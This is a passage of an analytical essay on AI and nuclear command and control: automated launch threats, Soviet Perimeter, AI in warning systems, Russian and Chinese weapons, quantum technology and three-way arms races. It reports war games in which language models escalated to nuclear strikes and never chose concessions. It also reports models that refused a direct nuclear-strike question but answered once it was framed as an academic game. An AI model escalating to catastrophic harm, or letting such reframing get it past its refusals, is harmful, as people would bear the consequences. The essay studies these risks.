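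But some leaders might gain from giving up control over nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagined a Russia that invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation, and a Russian president could always decide not to. If a computer would launch automatically, NATO could no longer count on the president backing down. Horowitz had already argued that fear of a quick conventional defeat could push states towards automation, and the Estonia scenario adds an offensive motive.

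In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea on British members of parliament and the public. Respondents read about the Estonian crisis. They found the nuclear threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. The advantage appeared only in limited circumstances.

The experiment tested how people respond to such a threat, so it doesn't show that any government would build the machine. Russia would also have to convince NATO that the system was real and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. That is hard to prove about software, and Russia could easily bluff. If the system did exist, it would be an obvious target for the hidden intrusions that Gartzke and Lindsay described.

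The Soviet Union set a partial precedent with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system that monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer. Soviet leaders had thus arranged in advance for a machine to determine who would make the choice to launch, though Mason may be right that no leader would give the choice itself to AI. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as defensive, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation. Two American commentators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own.

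### The war games behind the 95% figure

Shingler had also asked about a newspaper report that leading AI models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time in war games. She said she had not read the study, and Mason did not discuss it. It was almost certainly *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

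On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent that this was unintended.

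The 95% is the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Two of the actions above that level are threats against cities rather than attacks, so a weapon may have gone off in fewer than 20 games. Other accounts of the results differ. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for the use of battlefield weapons.

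All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules partly explain this. In one scenario the instructions told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, whoever held more territory at the deadline won everything. Threats against cities took full effect only after someone used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. No people played the same games for direct comparison. The models also acted alone, without advisers or officers who might refuse an order. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the games are not evidence about how any real command system would behave.

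In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Still, a model that seemed restrained in one setting was aggressive in another. Framing also mattered in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Several of its nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A military that tested an AI adviser only in calm conditions could misjudge the advice it would get in a crisis. Payne's three models are no longer the newest, but that lesson about testing applies whichever model a military buys.

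### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. In June 2026 the publication still listed the section among the barriers to automation, but warned that governments can change or ignore laws.

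The agreement with Xi is not binding. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) called it encouraging but said it remained to be seen whether later administrations would follow through. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) still called for agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

The wording matters too. Dead Hand might well satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop, because an officer made the final choice. The United States, Britain and France went further in an older promise, made in a 2022 United Nations paper, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that the State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version did not mention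 nuclear weapons.

### How AI can shape the decision anyway

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about the information that leads up to a launch order than about the order itself, which he thinks governments can fairly easily reserve for people. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many more sensors, intelligence tools and conventional weapons feed information into them, or could. If those outer systems use AI, a president may not know that it has shaped the information behind the decision.

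A single error can also be counted several times. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is about to attack. Image-recognition software then mistakes a training exercise for missile launchers leaving their base. A second program writes an intelligence summary from that result, and a third raises the threat level because of the summary. If each report is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not, someone who treats the three as independent warnings will put the chance of attack at about 50%. But all three depend on the same image, so the right estimate is about 1%. This could happen without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human still makes the decision.

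The excessive trust in machines that Horowitz described makes this more dangerous, and Shanahan expects that trust to be strongest when leaders are short of time and under stress. He adds that enemies could feed false information into the process, and that AI agents, which act across networks with little supervision, could behave in ways nobody planned. But he also thinks AI could make early warning more consistent, help verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer.

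Mason and Shanahan both expect AI to assist and people to decide. Mason would guard against errors by validating the models. He said that AI models reflect any bias in their training data and still make mistakes, and that the laboratories already know how to handle this because they check their computer simulations of weapons against experiments. That method works for physics and might also work for software that detects missiles, since test flights provide real examples. It is much harder to apply to software that judges whether a rival intends to attack, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no record to check the software against. Shanahan thinks war games and exercises are essential but can't reproduce the whole system in a real crisis.

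In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reported that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without the safeguards to manage it. The United States is modernising its command system, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the country's early-warning network already uses partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches.

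Shanahan's most practical proposal is to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the example, officials would then have known that software had written the summary, but not that all three warnings came from the same image. To learn that, they would also have needed a record of each report's sources. He wants governments to study these connections now because there may be no time to do so in a crisis.

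## Russia, China and the effects of perceived technological advantage

In the island example, A and B went to war because they disagreed about whether B's missiles would get through. Krause, Peh and Warren (2025) built a framework around such beliefs in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*. Juljan Krause and Spenser Warren were IGCC postdoctoral fellows at the time, and Kimberly Peh was at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research. They presented the work in March 2025 to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon research programme, but most of its facts date from mid-2024.

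### Why a lead and a lag can both be dangerous

Krause and colleagues examine whether a technology changes a state's real or perceived advantage, and whether it raises or lowers uncertainty between states. SMA's summary of the talk (2025) lists these two mechanisms, and the paper adds communication. A government that has seen many convincing fakes may doubt a genuine message from its rival, and automated systems may leave less time to send one. Krause and colleagues object to arguments that infer a weapon's effect on stability directly from its physical properties. A hypersonic glide vehicle is very fast, but so are the ballistic missiles that Russia and the United States have had for decades, so its speed may not change anyone's decision.

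A state that believes it has a technological lead may expect to lose little by fighting, even if the lead isn't real. Drones, for instance, let a state attack without risking its pilots. Krause and colleagues cite research by Marina Favaro and Heather Williams on the invasion of Ukraine, which Russia began believing that its military advantage would let it "impose and absorb costs".

A perceived lag can have the same effect. In a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with two colleagues, some teams had a cyber vulnerability in their nuclear command system. These teams mostly held back in mild crises, but in severe ones they became more willing to use their own cyber weapons to make up for the weakness. Some also turned to automation and "dead hand" orders to make their threats more convincing.

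Nobody has yet seen an emerging technology used in war, and this uncertainty tends to make governments assume the worst about a rival's plans. Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans merely suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence. Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead create another kind of uncertainty. A government that can't tell which warhead is coming may fire first, or it may respond so weakly that the attacker thinks it lacks resolve. Technology can also reduce uncertainty, for example if AI helps officials make sense of large amounts of warning data.

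### Whether anyone could test the theory

The framework allows both a technological lead and a lag to cause escalation, so almost any crisis will seem to confirm it. As it stands, it is closer to a checklist than a testable theory. Krause and colleagues say openly that it is not meant to be "determinative", and they call the effect of China's perceived weakness in AI "indeterminate", since it might make Beijing cautious or reckless.

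They do suggest a condition that would make it more precise, writing that China is more likely to be reckless if it believes its ability to retaliate is in greater danger. A researcher could compare lagging states that trusted their second-strike capability with those that didn't. The evidence of what leaders believed would have to come from before the crisis, because inferring their fear from their recklessness would be circular. A researcher could test Horowitz's claim that insecure states will take the greatest risks with AI in the same way.

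Asking whether each side expects the gap to widen or narrow would also sharpen the theory. Suppose both sides believe A has a 70% chance of winning a war with B today. If they expect that chance to fall to 50% in five years as B catches up, A has a reason to force a confrontation now, while B has a reason to wait. If they expect it to rise to 90% instead, B has a reason to act first. Both would have a reason to hurry only if they disagreed about the trend. This version makes testable predictions, and intelligence estimates and budgets provide a record of how governments expected the gap to change.

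### Russia's new nuclear weapons

Warren studied the Russian side more closely in two journal articles on five weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* (Warren, 2025) is about a possible war in Europe. The other article, in *Comparative Strategy*, is about nuclear deterrence between Russia and the United States. *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean* (Warren, 2025) summarises both on IGCC's blog.

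| Weapon | What it is | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A manoeuvring glide vehicle, released by a ballistic missile at a height of about 100 km, with a reported top speed of Mach 20 | Deployed in small numbers |
| Kinzhal | An air-launched ballistic missile that relies on speed and follows a predictable path | Used in Ukraine |
| Tsirkon | A manoeuvring cruise missile, mainly for attacking ships | Used in Ukraine |
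| Burevestnik | A cruise missile with a nuclear engine and a possible range of 10,000 to 20,000 km | In development |
| Poseidon | An underwater drone with a nuclear engine, designed to explode offshore | In development |

These weapons would threaten America's ability to retaliate only if they were better than Russia's existing ones at destroying American nuclear forces or the command system, and Warren found that they are not. Avangard is about as accurate as Russia's existing long-range missiles, and a ship carrying Tsirkon would have to come within a few miles of the American coast to reach even the western edge of the missile fields. Warren is more worried about a possible Russian anti-satellite weapon in space. Krause and colleagues explain that it could reach geosynchronous orbit, where the United States keeps important parts of its nuclear command system, while ground-based weapons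 can reliably hit only satellites in low orbit. A non-nuclear version might be more dangerous than a nuclear one, because a nuclear explosion would also damage Russia's satellites.

But the new weapons could protect Russia's ability to retaliate, because they are harder to intercept and the mobile ones are harder to destroy on the ground. According to Warren's abstract of the *Comparative Strategy* article in *Ongoing and Recent Research Projects*, this depends on whether Russia builds enough of them and whether its claims about them are true. The war in Ukraine gives reasons to doubt the claims. The first time Russia fired Kinzhals at Kyiv after American Patriot batteries arrived there, the batteries destroyed five out of six. The sixth damaged a battery, which was soon working again. Ukraine says it can also shoot down Tsirkon, but Warren considers that claim suspect.

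If the weapons are worse than advertised, as these doubts suggest, they threaten American forces even less than Warren found, but they also protect Russia less. The weaker protection matters little for now, because Russia's existing missiles can already overwhelm American missile defences, while the new weapons are insurance against better defences in future.

Burevestnik makes sense only as a weapon of retaliation. It would spread radiation along its whole flight path, beginning in Russia. A Russian leader might accept that after an American nuclear attack but would be very unlikely to accept it before one. Warren therefore advises American leaders not to believe threats to use Burevestnik first unless they think the Russian leadership is irrational.

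The effect on conventional and limited nuclear war is larger, though Warren still calls it minor. Tsirkon could threaten American aircraft carriers. A missile that reliably gets through defences would also let Russia carry out a limited nuclear strike with one weapon instead of a large salvo. NATO would be less likely to mistake a single-weapon strike for the start of a bigger attack, which might also make a Russian leader more willing to try one.

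Russia built these weapons partly out of fear. Warren argues that its leaders expected American missile defences and precision weapons to eventually destroy their ability to retaliate. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also names a perceived growth in American counterforce as one of two trends behind Russian strategy, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* mentions missile defence and national prestige as motives. Russia thought it was falling behind and responded by buying weapons that, by Warren's account, leave both sides able to retaliate, which is a better outcome than the framework's emphasis on escalation would suggest.

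Warren argues that Russia chose these particular weapons for status, because the government preferred weapons that were new or could be called the biggest or fastest of their kind. Fear doesn't explain the choice, since less exotic weapons could also have survived an attack. He develops the point in a chapter for *In Search of Strategic Advantage*, a volume on technological competition that Peh edited with Michael Albertson. CGSR, Peh's centre at Livermore, published it in November 2025. Russia was first to deploy hypersonic glide vehicles and cruise missiles, but Warren denies that it leads the race, because leading should mean gaining some strategic advantage. Sanctions, a shortage of money and the emigration of skilled people hold Russia back.

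### What China gains from hypersonic weapons

China's hypersonic weapons don't threaten American nuclear deterrence either, according to Krause and colleagues, but they could do more to change a regional war. The DF-17, a missile that carries a glide vehicle, can reach targets roughly 1,000 to 1,500 miles away, including American bases in the Pacific. The YJ-21 is designed to attack ships. American missile defences in the region might stop some ordinary missiles, but hypersonic weapons would be harder to intercept. Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan might then doubt that the United States could defend them.

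In July 2021 China tested a hypersonic weapon that went into orbit before coming down. It flew more than 40,000 km and narrowly missed its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, while most American warning radars face north. But infrared satellites would detect the launch and the descent, and the weapon is probably too inaccurate for a first strike on missile silos.

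The American reaction to the test shows how a perceived lag can lead to demands for an arms build-up. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, called the test a "near Sputnik moment", and lawmakers asked for more spending on hypersonic weapons. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) argued that this alarm was misplaced, noting that the Soviet Union had worked on the same orbital approach in the 1960s.

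SMA's summary concludes that China is more likely than Russia to benefit from new technology and may therefore be more inclined to disturb the balance of power. The first claim follows from the evidence on hypersonic weapons. The second is less certain because it assumes that a state with a new advantage will want to use it. If that were generally true, it would also apply to the United States, but Krause and colleagues leave American technology out of their assessment. Kroenig's argument that it matters who has the technology could justify the omission, but then the conclusion would depend largely on political aims.

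### Quantum technology

Krause specialises in quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small objects such as single photons to compute, communicate or measure. Krause has argued on IGCC's blog that the United Nations should pass a resolution on quantum technology, as it did on AI. In *The Quantum Revolution*, Freymann recommends treating quantum computing, communication and sensing as separate races, because they are developing at different speeds and raise different strategic questions.

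Russia is well behind in quantum computing. Its 2019 plan called for a machine with 30 to 100 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2024, and in 2023 its nuclear agency demonstrated one with 16. Krause and colleagues warn that qubit count is a poor measure of performance, but they see little or no strategic effect from Russia's efforts. SMA's summary stresses China's recent breakthroughs in quantum computing, but the paper itself put the United States ahead in computing and found China's clearest lead in satellite communication. CNAS (2026) also says the United States leads in quantum innovation.

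Quantum communication is a way of sharing the secret keys that encrypt messages. The two sides exchange photons, and anyone who intercepts the photons disturbs them, which reveals the interception. The signal fades after about 100 km on the ground, and a relay can't simply copy and amplify it, because that would also disturb the photons. Photons travel much further through space, so China launched a quantum satellite, Micius, in 2016. Chinese scientists have exchanged keys over 4,600 km by combining satellite and ground links.

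The value of quantum communication is disputed. The photons may be secure, but hackers have broken into the ordinary equipment at either end, and the American and British signals intelligence agencies see little value in the method. Krause and colleagues call a wholesale dismissal "somewhat myopic". If China moved its most important communications onto such a network, American intelligence would learn less about its plans. Under the framework, Washington's greater uncertainty could be dangerous even if China gained no new weapon.

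Quantum sensors may matter sooner, and they could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A submerged submarine can't receive satellite navigation signals, and its best current instruments drift by about 1.8 km a day. A 50-fold improvement, which some researchers think possible, would cut that to 36 metres. More precise navigation would help submarines stay hidden, which would make a second strike more secure, but other quantum sensors could help find them. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* reports that China and Russia are both investing in magnetic and gravity sensors, and warns that American submarines could lose some of their ability to move undetected.

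The sensors' limited range is a reason for caution about such warnings. Krause and colleagues give a detection range of six kilometres or more for the most sensitive magnetic sensors, up from several hundred metres. At six kilometres, one sensor covers about 113 square kilometres. A hypothetical patrol area of a million square kilometres would need nearly 9,000 sensors, even with no overlap. They would be much more useful in a narrow strait or along a coast.

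In 2018 a Chinese defence company reported success with a prototype quantum radar, which raised fears that China would soon be able to detect American stealth bombers. Krause and colleagues judge that the concern was unwarranted, since the technology's benefits are still largely theoretical and a long-range version would be extremely expensive.

### AI in the Russian and Chinese armed forces

In 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has not come close to leading. It ranked 12th for AI patents in 2019, and its drones in Ukraine mostly lacked AI despite earlier boasts. It has had more success with electronic warfare, where one of its systems probably chooses which enemy communications to jam and how. Russia also plans to use AI in its early-warning radars and missile defences. If these systems worked, leaders in Moscow might worry less about a surprise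 attack, which could make a crisis calmer. Krause and colleagues are more concerned that Russia will use AI to produce convincing fakes, which would make its genuine signals harder to believe.

China's military writers expect a larger change, which they call "intelligentized" warfare. They imagine war as a contest between systems of sensors, networks, weapons and commanders, in which AI connects the parts and shortens the time between seeing a target and hitting it. By one estimate, China's armed forces spend at least $1.6 billion a year on AI research. Yet in mid-2024 much of the programme was still an aspiration. Chinese researchers complained of poor training data and incompatible equipment, and some senior officers didn't trust the systems.

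According to Krause and colleagues, China's military regards itself as weaker than America's, and many Chinese commentators think AI will erode strategic stability. Some fear that it will help the United States find and destroy Chinese nuclear forces. Krause and colleagues call the effect of this perceived disadvantage indeterminate. It could make China more careful, or it could tempt China to rely on AI when deciding whether to launch during an attack, which would leave very little time to correct a false alarm. AI has changed a great deal since mid-2024, and Chinese leaders may now see the gap differently.

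China's secrecy adds to the problem. Its leaders are deliberately vague about what "intelligentization" means, and they consider ambiguity about nuclear forces part of deterrence. They also treat every technology as having both civilian and military uses. A foreign government watching a Chinese laboratory therefore has little information and may assume the worst.

### Why three states can't all match the other two

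These fears become harder to manage when each state has two rivals to watch. On IGCC's 2024 podcast, John Scott of Los Alamos pointed out that in a race between the United States, Russia and China, each "will always have less than the other two combined". In 2026, Thom Mason added that two rivals need not be allies to cause this problem, because one might take advantage of a war that the other had started.

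Suppose each state wants at least as many warheads as the other two together. If U, R and C are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, that requires:

U ≥ R + C

R ≥ U + C

C ≥ U + R

Adding the three lines gives U + R + C ≥ 2(U + R + C), which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. Adding just the first two gives 0 ≥ 2C, so the United States and Russia can't both reach the goal if China has even one warhead.

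In a simplified example, the United States and Russia have 5,000 warheads each and China has 1,000, the number Scott said it was reportedly building towards by 2030. The United States increases its arsenal to 6,000 to match both rivals. Russia then needs 7,000, and the United States needs 8,000. The race continues indefinitely, even if China builds nothing more. Jerry Brown, on the same podcast, called this way of defining American security a formula for a "never-ending race".

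Alexandra Bell, then a State Department official responsible for nuclear affairs, replied that deterrence doesn't require matching competitors' arsenals. Bell cited Pranay Vaddi of the National Security Council, who had said that the United States did not need as many weapons as its competitors combined to deter them. Mason's account of deterrence between two states implies much the same, since it depends on having enough weapons left after an attack.

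If each of three countries needs 100 surviving warheads to deter each rival, or 200 in all, and 20% of its arsenal would survive a joint attack by both, it needs 1,000 warheads. All three can have 1,000 at once. Rivals' extra warheads matter only if they reduce the share that survives, and they do little against submarines that nobody can find. Better sensors could matter more, since each country would need 2,000 warheads if they cut the surviving share to 10%.

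America's counterforce policy is the weak point in Bell's reply. If the United States wants to be able to destroy Chinese missile silos as well as retaliate, each new silo is another target, and it will want more warheads as China's arsenal grows. Mason left open whether deterring two rivals at once requires a larger force.

No treaty now restrains that choice. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Posture in 2025 and Beyond* had noted it would. Mason said in May 2026 that the American modernisation programme had not yet increased the number of warheads, but might do so.

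The treaty's end also affects the uncertainty that worries Krause and colleagues. Bell had wanted Russia to resume exchanging data and allowing inspections, so that neither side would plan its forces based on mistaken beliefs about the other's. With China, whose forces are very different, Bell proposed starting with crisis communications.
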